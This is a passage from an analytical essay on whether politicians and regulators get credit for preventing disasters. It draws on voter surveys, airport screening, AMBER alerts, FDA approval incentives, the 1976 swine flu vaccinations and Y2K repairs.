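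In the part of the survey most relevant to elections, respondents imagined that their state's governor was running for a second term. Each respondent rated four versions of the governor: one who had raised spending on prevention, one who had raised it on relief, one who had raised both, and one who had raised neither. Any governor who had raised spending had also raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Scores run from 0 (would definitely not vote for the governor) to 1 (definitely would).

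| Type of spending | Governor raised it | Governor did not raise it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.569 | 0.439 | 0.130 |
| Relief | 0.483 | 0.446 | 0.037 |

Gilens and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.129 for prevention spending and 0.039 for relief spending, a ratio of 3.3, after adjusting for whether respondents were asked to imagine that they had voted for the governor before. Raising prevention spending increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Prevention also had the larger effect when the analysis used only the first governor each person saw, so the result doesn't depend on people comparing the four versions.

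A real governor would probably gain less than this. Imagining a past vote for the governor raised the score by only 0.041, less than a third of the effect of prevention spending, but real voters are far more loyal than that. The invented governor also had no party, no opponent and no record on schools or crime, so respondents had almost nothing but disaster spending to judge. In the published questionnaire, the governor questions come after the nineteen reasons, one of which is that a dollar of prevention saves $15, and few real voters will have read that just before voting.

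A more important limitation for judging safety policy is that respondents were told the governor had spent money on prevention, but not whether the money prevented anything. The experiment therefore shows that people like politicians who announce prevention, so a politician would gain as much from announcing a symbolic measure as a useful one.

### Real votes on prevention

To check that their respondents meant what they said, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures on natural disaster prevention since 1990 and found twelve. Legislatures had put eleven of them on a general election ballot as referendums, and nine of those (82%) passed. Of all the referendums that legislatures put on general election ballots from 1990 to 2016, on any subject, 75% passed.

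This evidence is encouraging but thin. One more defeat would have brought the rate down to 73%, slightly below the general average. At least one measure on the list, which let Louisiana use its stabilisation fund for costs linked to federally declared disasters, sounds more like relief than prevention. Legislatures also choose what to put on the ballot and when, and may hold back proposals they expect to lose.

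The best-documented case is California's Proposition 1E, which in 2006 authorised about $4 billion of borrowing for levees and other flood defences. It won 64% of the vote, and in a poll two weeks earlier, 60% of those with an opinion had supported it. Voters in Los Angeles and Orange counties backed it too, although most of the work would be far away in the Central Valley. Experts had called the valley's levees a time bomb in January 2005, but Healy and Malhotra point out that large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans later that year.

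A referendum also helps prevention more than an ordinary election does, because the ballot names the levee and voters don't have to remember who paid for it.

### Support without much attention to value

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. In the groups that had heard nothing about how well preparedness works, the median respondent gave it about 48%. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half and write about mass opposition to long-term investment, while Gilens and colleagues read the same number as support. Gilens and colleagues' reading seems fairer, because preparedness got only about 6% of the federal money in Healy and Malhotra's data.

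Bechtel and Mannino told another group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This information raised the average amount for preparedness from $44 million to about $50 million. The increase was small given the size of the claimed savings, which suggests that ignorance of the savings explains only part of people's choices.

They also described a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, and varied its price. Average support was 6.3 on a ten-point scale when the dam cost $14 million, and 6.8 when it cost $2 million. People may well want prevention without having much sense of whether a particular project is good value, and a politician who knows this has little reason to pick the best one.

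### Can both findings be true?

Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters fail to reward prevention because they seldom hear about it. The researchers told survey respondents what the governor had done, but voters in an election would have to find out for themselves, and news coverage of disasters tends to focus on the damage under way.

We can estimate how uninformed voters would have to be for the county results to be consistent with the governor experiment. In the county results, preparedness spending has at most about a sixth of relief's effect on votes (0.06, the top of the margin of error, against 0.347). If people who know about both kinds of spending reward prevention 3.3 times as strongly as relief, as in the governor experiment, the findings are consistent when at most about five voters hear about a rise in preparedness for every 100 who hear about a rise in relief. If informed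 voters reward the two equally, the limit is about 17.

Neither number is absurd, since anyone who gets a relief cheque knows about it and hardly anyone follows grants for redrawing flood maps. The calculation is crude because the survey included no amounts of money, but it shows that the two studies don't have to contradict each other.

The closest thing to a real test is Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started in the late 1990s. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each for disaster preparedness, and made a point of involving local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because FEMA chose the communities and they may have differed in other ways. (The Bush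 administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage it was later credited with limiting.)

Self-interest, as well as ignorance, could reconcile the results. In the county study, the voters who rewarded relief had mostly received money themselves. Nobody in the governor experiment received any relief, so the experiment left out what seems to make relief popular. A voter might sincerely prefer prevention for the country and still vote for the president who sent her money to repair her barn. If so, publicity for prevention would help less than the survey implies.

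Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so their data can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them with a field experiment, telling a random selection of voters about an incumbent's record on prevention shortly before an election and comparing the results with those in places that got no message.

### What legislators think voters want

Politicians respond to what they think voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. According to the summary by Gilens and colleagues, members of the public who saw their own state's figures wanted spending on each to be about six times higher, though it is easy to support more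 spending in a survey.

Better polling alone may not lead legislators to support prevention, because they can misjudge what voters want and still be right about what voters reward. If prevention has won no votes in past elections, a politician who expects no votes for it has read the results correctly. The 2035 Initiative adds that legislators respond to what they think voters prefer, but remain more willing to spend on relief than on preparedness. Correcting their beliefs about voters would then close only part of the gap between support for relief and support for preparedness.

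Publicity may influence officials more directly. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment by Mullin and Hansen, who told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that needed a substantial tax increase. They may have been thinking more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit.

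In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says "you are wrong" to officials who think voters won't reward spending on prevention, or will even punish it. He says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain why it is necessary. The evidence that voters won't punish prevention is fairly good, since the surveys support this and Healy and Malhotra found no significant penalty. The evidence that voters will reward it depends much more on officials explaining why it is needed.

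### Hazards with little history

The $7.37 estimate was possible because floods have a long record. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's observations, a county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before the election. Nobody can run the same calculation for a catastrophic AI failure, so an official who wants to spend money on preventing one cannot honestly give voters such a figure.

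Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than people who had not, whether the study measured experience by respondents' own accounts or by local records of damage and injuries. They did find more support among patient people. *The Moral Foundations of Preparedness* (2024) found more support for federal preparedness spending among people who put more weight on care and fairness. Patience and moral values don't depend on having lived through a disaster, so they could also lead people to support action against an unfamiliar danger.

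Polls about disease give some further grounds for optimism. In the 2023 survey, Gilens and colleagues asked some people about natural disasters and others about public health disasters, and found nearly the same support for more spending on prevention. But pandemics were already familiar by then. A Kaiser Family Foundation poll from June 2016 may be a better comparison, because the Zika virus was then a new worry for Americans. Among people who had heard at least a little about it, 85% wanted the country to invest more in preventing its spread. However, the question didn't include a cost, and people already knew what a virus was and roughly how governments fight one.

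A nation's experience may matter more than an individual's, but its influence fades. In late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the questions differed, which may explain some of the fall. If attention can fade that quickly in a city that recently flooded, it seems unlikely to last for a disaster that has never happened.

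The surveys also asked people to choose between prevention and relief, a choice that may not arise for AI because relief is a weak alternative when the harm would be very large or impossible to repair. In such cases prevention competes with cheaper products, faster research or lower taxes, and a 69% majority for prevention over relief is weak evidence of how prevention would do against those. Climate policy gives reason for caution, since Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that public opposition to some climate proposals can be strong when the personal costs are obvious, and that the subject has become one of the most partisan in politics.

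## What have highly visible safety measures achieved in other fields?

In January 1973, US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, which every passenger could see, and airports in other countries soon followed. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that hijackings worldwide, which had exceeded 16 a quarter, immediately fell by almost 11 a quarter and stayed down. The detectors reduced hijackings, but whether they made people safer overall depends on what the would-be hijackers did instead.

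### Metal detectors and substitution

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for substitution in quarterly records of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their model predicts the number of each type of attack from the recent numbers of all the types. For hijackings it has roughly this form:

hijackings this quarter = baseline + effects of recent attacks of every type + c × D

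D is 0 before airports installed the detectors and 1 afterwards, so c measures how much the number of hijackings changed when the detectors were installed. Similar equations show whether other types of attack became more or less common at the same time.

Sandler reports 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. That makes nearly 19 extra attacks against 14 avoided, although this sum leaves out a fall in incidents involving diplomats and counts every attack equally. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) note in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did.

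The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site, which evaluates crime-prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" based on a review of five studies. On average, tighter security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant. The site gave its rating because hijackings fell, so screening has official credit for reducing one kind of attack, although nobody has shown that total attacks fell. Four of the five studies covered the same two decades, so they are hardly independent tests.

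Some of the apparent substitution may be coincidence. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed the time between hijackings, using detailed records of 828 cases. It found that the policies studied, including metal detectors, made hijackings by non-terrorists less likely but had no significant effect on hijackings by terrorists. Many hijackers of that period wanted to get to Cuba or to collect a ransom. Someone who wanted to reach Cuba had no reason to kidnap an ambassador instead when metal detectors made hijacking harder. If people like this account for most of the fall in hijackings, something else may explain part of the rise in kidnappings and assassinations.

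Dugan and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Landes that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976, mainly of US aircraft, without passenger screening and without the higher chance of arrest. Only 11 took place. Maintaining the gain took further work, though, because hijackers later got past the metal detectors with plastic guns and bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

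Other conspicuous measures did worse. In October 1984, President Reagan signed two "get tough" laws, one of which allowed life sentences for taking American hostages. Sandler reports that the laws had no statistically detectable effect on attacks against US targets, and that several United Nations conventions and resolutions had none on the attacks they covered. The US laws let politicians show where they stood, but most attacks on Americans happened abroad, where the US depended on other governments to hand over suspects.

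Some measures that passengers couldn't see did better. After Cuba made hijacking a crime, fewer hijackers tried to divert flights there. Sandler also expects policies that drain terrorists' resources to work better than barriers, because terrorists are less able to respond by switching to other kinds of attack. But there is little evidence for this, and covert work is as hard for researchers to assess as for the voters in Bueno de Mesquita's model.

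### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors to more than 6,000 planes. It issued a press release when it set the standard and another when the airlines met the deadline. The government also spent heavily on air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers.

Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the two using a simple formula:

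cost per life saved = yearly cost / (share of the risk removed × yearly deaths without the measures)

Stewart and Mueller assumed that, without new security, terrorists would repeat September 11 once a decade and kill an average of 300 people a year. They also assumed that police work and screening before boarding would remove half the risk, and they divided the other half equally between stronger doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals, or about 16.7% each. But marshals can only help if they are on the plane. Stewart and Mueller put the chance of that at one in ten, which cut the marshals' share to 1.67%.

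The doors cost about $40 million a year and save 50 lives on these assumptions, or $800,000 per life. The marshals cost $900 million a year and save five lives, or $180 million per life. US regulators typically accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

The split between the measures is guesswork, so Stewart and Mueller varied it. The last row below is an extra calculation using their formula.

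| Assumption | Cost per life saved by doors | Cost per life saved by marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $0.8 million | $180 million |
| Security before boarding removes 80% of the risk | $2 million | $450 million |
| Security before boarding removes none of it | $0.4 million | $90 million |
| Passengers and crew do not resist | $0.53 million | $120 million |
| One such attack a century, not one a decade | $8 million | $1.8 billion |

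The doors pass in every row of the table, while the marshals never do. Even if marshals were the only measure that worked, they would cost $30 million per life saved. The formula leaves out economic damage, and including it would make both measures look better. But on the best estimate, each attack would have to cause about $540 billion in losses, counting both lives and damage, to justify the marshals' cost.

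This comparison doesn't favour hidden measures. The doors are easy to inspect, while the marshals mix with the passengers and their director would say only that they covered "more than 5 percent" of flights. The public could see that the programme was large and its officers were armed, but not how few flights they covered. By 2007 the marshals had made 59 arrests, none related to terrorism.

The airline pilot Patrick Smith, whom Stewart and Mueller quote, thinks resistance by passengers matters most, and it costs nothing. Before September 11, crews expected hijackers to land and negotiate, so they cooperated. The passengers on the fourth plane that morning learned what had happened to the other planes and fought back. No agency paid for or created this change, and any official would find it hard to claim credit for it.

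The cockpit doors also have drawbacks. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. By Stewart and Mueller's best estimate, the doors save that many lives in the US in three years.

In a later article in the *Journal of Transportation Security*, Stewart and Mueller found that police and joint terrorism task forces were worth their cost, which supports the case for less visible work. But so were dogs and conspicuous patrol teams. Air marshals were again not worth their cost, and neither were officers who watch passengers for suspicious behaviour, so a measure's visibility to the public was a poor guide to its value.

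### Checkpoint tests and "security theater"

The US government tests its airport checkpoints by sending undercover staff through them with banned items. It keeps the detailed results secret, but in June 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had got mock explosives or weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017, ABC reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round of tests.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, prefers to publicise the guns its officers find, of which there were 6,737 in 2023. This figure is a poor measure of protection against terrorists, because many of the owners had forgotten they were carrying a gun.

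The covert tests are more informative, but they don't show that checkpoints are useless. The testers knew the system and didn't risk prison if caught. A real attacker has to worry about even a small chance of detection, especially when working in a group, though nobody knows how many attackers this deters. If screeners catch only 3 armed people in 70, and each person's chance is independent, a team of 19 (the number of hijackers on September 11) has a 56% chance of having at least one member caught.

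Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, popularised the term "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One of his examples is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after September 11 and who, he says, had no bullets in their guns. The term doesn't cover every visible airport measure. Stewart and Mueller cite Schneier among the experts who think stronger cockpit doors are one of the few effective measures since 2001.

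Schneier later qualified his criticism. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abduction. Schneier put a baby's risk of abduction from a hospital at about 1 in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent little harm. But they were cheap, and they calmed parents whose fear far exceeded the danger. Schneier thought security theatre can be worthwhile when people feel less safe than they are, but is harmful when it makes them feel safer than they are.

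Reassurance can even save lives. Driving a long distance is usually riskier than flying, so a harmless show of security that persuades a frightened traveller to fly can make her safer. Sandler also thinks the psychological benefit of security spending after September 11 was very high, though difficult to value. He adds that the government's political benefit arguably depends more on the perception of security than on the reality. This complicates Schneier's defence, because officials can earn the same credit for reassuring people whose fears are justified.

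Cost also matters. A bracelet is cheap, while the TSA was spending more than $6 billion a year when Stewart and Mueller wrote. Mueller and Stewart, writing for the Cato Institute, argue that fear of the reaction keeps officials from relaxing measures that aren't worth the money.

### AMBER alerts

Authorities issue AMBER alerts through phones, broadcasts and road signs to ask the public to look for an abducted child. Broadcasters and police in Texas set up the first scheme after a man abducted and murdered nine-year-old Amber Hagerman in 1996, and every US state now has one. On its *AMBER Alert* page, the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs credits the alerts with the recovery of 1,312 children by the end of 2025.

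The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which helps distribute the alerts, lists 185 of them in its *2023 AMBER Alert Report* (2024), of which 30 turned out to be hoaxes or mistakes. Of the 155 genuine cases, 49 ended in a safe recovery as a direct result of the alert. In another 104, the search ended without the alert getting direct credit.

The number of successes is not very stable. NCMEC's *2022 AMBER Alert Report* (2023) attributes only 16 successes to alerts, although the number of alerts was almost the same. Better use of phone messages might explain some of the increase, but so could a change in how police reported or classified cases.

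An alert can help find a child without preventing harm. Griffin, Williams and Kadleck (2022), in *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, used media accounts of 472 alerts from 2012 to 2015 to study what would have happened without them. If alerts often save children from being killed, the cases in which an alert worked should look more dangerous than those in which the child came home safely without its help. Griffin and colleagues found that the two groups were similar on everything they could measure. The abductor's relationship to the child predicted the outcome, but the alert's performance did not. Griffin's earlier study, *An empirical examination of AMBER Alert 'successes'*, reached a similar conclusion from 333 publicised successes.

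Delay is the other problem. NBC Connecticut cites research finding that 74% of abducted children who were murdered died within three hours of disappearing. In the 2023 cases with known times, police issued only 7 of 122 alerts within an hour of the child being reported missing, and 49 within three hours. Measured from the abduction itself, the delays were longer. Alerts can work quickly once they are issued. Of the 67 children whose recovery NCMEC credits to alerts that year, 48 were safe within three hours of the alert.

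In 22 of the 49 successful cases, the abductor gave up the child or contacted the police after hearing the alert, or after somebody used it to persuade them. Supporters can reasonably call this deterrence, but Griffin's results suggest that people who give up so easily were unlikely to kill anyway. In 15 of the year's genuine cases, the abductor was apparently stealing a car and had probably taken the child by accident.

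Griffin calls AMBER Alerts "crime control theater." John Bischoff of NCMEC replies that police must decide without hindsight, and that "over 1,200 children" would disagree with the critics. His first point is better, because an officer who knows only that a father has taken his daughter and made threats can't wait to learn whether he meant them. Cynthia Murray adds in *AMBER Alert Program Turns 30* (2026) that the system pushed police to treat abductions more urgently, a benefit that a count of successful alerts wouldn't measure.

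The deaths also suggest that family abductions serious enough for an alert are not all harmless custody disputes, though the numbers are small. From 2019 to 2023, searchers found 29 children dead in cases with alerts. NCMEC had initially classed nine of these as family abductions and seven as nonfamily abductions. Family abductions outnumbered nonfamily abductions by about three to two in both 2022 and 2023, so the risk of death per case may have been similar.

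It therefore seems fair to claim only that the alerts help to find some children sooner and may occasionally save a life. We can infer very little from the official total about how often this happens.

Overuse can make alerts less effective. CBS News' *The Amber Alert has a problem* reports that Texas issued 54 alerts in 2024, three times as many as in 2016 and far more than any other state. Dee Anderson, a former sheriff who helped start the system, says it is "easier to say 'Yes'" than to refuse a desperate parent. A RAND study found that 29.5% of Texans had switched off at least one type of emergency alert, the highest rate in the country. People who opted out of AMBER alerts also seemed more likely to opt out of warnings about weather and other immediate threats. Needless AMBER alerts may therefore lead some people to miss a tornado warning and die, although the study can't prove that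 the alerts caused people to opt out.

Less conspicuous changes could improve AMBER Alerts. CBS found that 48% of more than 200 Texas alerts gave no information about a vehicle, even though recognising the vehicle was the most common way that alerts succeeded in 2023. *Improving AMBER Alerts* (Cain, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) reports a national experiment in which few people clicked on a link. Those who didn't click understood and remembered complete, plainly worded messages better than the usual ones.

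Police can also use cameras that read licence plates to search for a car without waking people across a whole state. No study has compared these cameras directly with AMBER alerts, and the two can work together. In a 2026 Florida case described by AMBER Advocate, the cameras helped investigators identify and track a suspect's vehicle. The sheriff credited a member of the public who then matched its number plate to the alert and called the police, who found the girl inside, unhurt.

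## How does fear of blame change what regulators do?

A regulator who decides whether a product may go on sale can err by approving something harmful or by blocking something useful. Both mistakes can kill people, but usually only a harmful approval gets the regulator into trouble. If a regulator approves a heart drug that causes strokes, the victims can be identified from their medical records and can hire lawyers, and the regulator's signature is on the approval. If the regulator instead blocks a heart drug that would have worked, some patients die of heart disease, but their deaths look like any others from the disease. Their families don't complain because they never learn that a drug could have saved them.

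In an example with invented numbers, a regulator receives 100 new drugs, of which 20 are harmful and 80 are useful, and can't be sure which are which. Each harmful drug it approves kills 100 people, and each useful drug it blocks would have saved 50. If the regulator asks for more evidence, it catches more of the harmful drugs but also blocks more of the useful ones.

| Evidence required | Harmful drugs approved | Useful drugs blocked | Deaths from approved drugs | Deaths from blocked drugs | All deaths |
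|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 400 | 400 | **800** |
| High | 1 | 30 | 100 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Very high | 0 | 60 | **0** | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The medium standard is best for patients. But an official who is blamed only for deaths from approved drugs will choose the very high standard, which leads to almost four times as many deaths, though none that anyone can trace to a decision. Such an official would be safest approving nothing.

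Real regulators do approve drugs, so they must feel some pressure to approve them. If a death from a blocked drug brings a tenth as much blame as a death from an approved one, the official in the example chooses the high standard, and 1,600 people die. If it brings more than about 27% as much, the official chooses the medium standard. The official can therefore choose well even if the two kinds of death bring unequal blame, as long as neither goes almost unnoticed.

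### Thalidomide and the FDA's reputation

The most famous success of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was its refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe that turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, one of the agency's medical reviewers, held up the approval in the early 1960s, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* quotes a commentary on what other FDA staff learned from her honours: "there is no credit to be gained for lives saved" by acting quickly. The institute campaigns for less regulation, but the incentive it describes is real.

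Kelsey is also an exception to the rule that nobody gets thanked for preventing a disaster. Americans could see what she had prevented, because other countries had approved the drug.

In 1962 Congress responded to the thalidomide scandal by requiring companies to show that new drugs work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute finds this ironic, since the trouble with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. That is a fair comment on the politics, but the rule had a better justification than the scandal, because a useless drug can harm patients who take it instead of one that works.

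Congress kept looking for bad approvals. In the 1970s, Senator Edward Kennedy investigated alleged pro-industry bias among FDA reviewers. Citeline's obituary of the agency's head at the time, *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)* (1991), describes the period as one of unusually harsh public criticism.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains the agency's behaviour through its reputation, which involves more than fear of approving the next thalidomide. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) argue that an agency has a long-run reputation for reliable expertise and a short-run reputation for acting promptly, and that these can conflict. Anyone can see that an agency has missed a deadline, and Congress can punish it at once by cutting its budget. The harm from a hasty approval is uncertain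 and emerges slowly, if at all, so under a strict deadline, delay can become a more visible mistake than haste.

### When patients made delay visible

AIDS patients did much to bring this about. Dying patients who knew of a promising drug that the FDA hadn't approved were victims of delay who could speak to reporters. In October 1988, activists demonstrated outside the agency's headquarters. An interviewee in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* recalls that FDA staff had focused so hard on protecting public health that "they didn't realize they were protecting people to death."

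In a separate study, Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease got more media coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients had more money. Changes in the party or ideology of Congress and the president seemed to make no difference. This pressure can correct an agency's excessive caution, but it helps the patients who are best at getting attention, who may not be those who would gain most from a faster decision.

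In 1992 Congress gave the FDA money from industry fees and, in return, set deadlines for its reviews. The agency had to meet them for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. The deadline for the most important new drugs was six months. Carpenter and colleagues found that, under these deadlines, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before 1992, there was no such rush in the sixth month.

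They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

Drugs that take until the deadline may be harder to judge. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and got similar results when they compared these drugs with ones that had taken about as long before deadlines existed. This makes the difficulty of judging the drugs a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also accept that the deadlines may do more good than harm overall, because patients get useful drugs sooner.

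The fear of approving something harmful didn't go away. Instead of rejecting a drug, the FDA could send an "approvable" letter, which asked for more work before approval. Pharmaceutical Executive reports a count of 35 such letters from 2001 to 2004, with an average delay of 20 months, and then 36 in less than two years from January 2006. The magazine asks whether the FDA had raised its safety standards or was waiting for political controversy to pass. The letters alone don't show which, and that ambiguity is presumably part of their appeal to officials who fear blame.

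### Is the FDA too strict or too lax?

*The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 Cato Institute essay, describes one school that thought the FDA approved drugs too readily and another that thought it rejected them too readily. The essay finds no obvious way to decide between them.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to answer that question separately for each disease. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. They used data on the burden of each disease to weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, and calculated which threshold would do the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and by their account had no existing therapy, they put the best threshold at 27.9%, because a patient with so little to lose should accept a much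 larger risk that the drug is useless. For prostate cancer, the best threshold was stricter than the usual one, at 1.2% according to a commentary published by FEE, a free-market group.

On these figures, the standard is far too strict for one cancer and too lax by a factor of about two for another. Fear of visible victims alone should make it too strict everywhere, so the pattern looks more like the result of applying one rule to very different diseases. A uniform rule also appeals to officials who fear blame, because those who follow it can't easily be accused of favouritism.

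The commentary from FEE argues that the study understates the harm caused by caution. Big trials are expensive, so a strict regulator also reduces how many drugs companies develop. But the same reasoning can support strictness. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, point out that companies decide what to submit by anticipating what the regulator will do, so a lower standard could attract worse drugs.

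Suppose half the drugs that companies test work, and a trial passes 95% of those. With a 27.9% threshold, about 23% of the drugs that pass would be useless. If the easier test then attracted so many ineffective drugs that only a quarter of those tested worked, the figure would be about 47%. Nobody knows how strongly companies would react, so the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is much less certain than the precision of 27.9% implies.

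Recent FDA decisions have also been too mixed to explain by caution alone. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reports about 20 rejections or refusals of rare-disease drugs in the eight months to March 2026, but also an approval that relied on published case reports and a literature review. The FDA also refused to review a new flu vaccine, then reversed that decision within days. Who runs an agency can matter as much as the incentives all its leaders share.

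### The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

In February 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. It spread to more than 200 of them, though nobody found it in the surrounding towns. Sencer and Millar (2006) describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Both men had a good deal at stake, since David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) and Donald Millar ran the programme.

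The government had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and if they slaughtered the roosters at the end of the season, as usual, they couldn't start again for months. Almost all of the government's vaccine advisers wanted to offer the vaccine to the whole population, but one preferred to make it and store it. A March memo to the health secretary included the argument that "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness." President Ford agreed, and announced the $137 million programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines.

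A stockpile would have protected the government from the worst accusation, that it had no vaccine in a pandemic, and nobody would have been injected until the virus appeared somewhere else. Health officials feared that by then it would be spreading faster than they could vaccinate. The programme took ten weeks to vaccinate 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the country, which partly supports their concern. In 1918, however, about four months passed between the first outbreak at an army base and the widespread ones.

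The manufacturers soon feared blame too, and refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects. Their refusal made people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a scheme to compensate people harmed by vaccines, but the Surgeon General's office returned it with the handwritten note "This is not a problem."

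Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had been vaccinated. Some cases would have occurred anyway, but there seemed to be more than chance would explain. Later estimates put the excess at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 people. Sencer and Millar call the CDC's own system for finding side effects the programme's Trojan horse, and an agency that looked less carefully might have had less trouble that winter.

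Officials suspended the vaccinations on 16 December. No swine flu had appeared, so even a very small risk now outweighed the benefit. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

Sencer and Millar maintain that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. They do regret Ford's prominent role, because it made the programme look political and made it harder to change or stop. Their argument for preparing a vaccine seems right given what officials knew in March. The case for starting injections in October, after a summer without swine flu, is much weaker. Califano did not draw this distinction in his decision, which fits Fishman and Klunover's model, where an official who acts loses office once everyone learns that no disaster was coming. The episode also harmed the public. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu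 Outbreak* quotes a verdict that the affair "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination."

### The year-2000 computer repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) estimates that the US spent $100 billion preventing this, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost at $300 to $500 billion, though he warns that the evidence is poor.

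The Senate committee found hundreds of faults after the date change but no serious disruption. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 after a fault made a film appear a century overdue. A more serious fault in England caused a laboratory system to miscalculate women's ages and give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. There were probably more faults than anyone recorded, because companies had no reason to report problems they had quietly fixed.

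Martyn Thomas, who led the international year-2000 work of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, regards the repairs as a major success. Tests at two sites suggest that such repairs were not a waste. Engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set its computers' clocks forward, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did the same at a car factory, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out.

The economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that the Y2K bug would cause little trouble. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on it was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems it would have been cheaper to fix faults as they appeared. His best evidence is that organisations that had done little to prepare, including many small businesses and whole countries, had few problems. Italy's official committee on the bug, for example, first met in February 1999.

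Thomas quotes figures that allow a rough comparison. They divide each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, as a stand-in for its number of computers. The US spent $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. So Italy did quite a lot that year. But the US had already been spending for years, and its total of $100 billion comes to about $580 per line. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, it got a similar result for about a sixth of the price. (Its courthouse computers did get some prisoners' dates wrong by 100 years.)

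The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* mentions South Korea and Russia as other countries that sceptics cite. By Thomas's account, about 900 families in South Korea lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. These problems were real, but small for a whole country.

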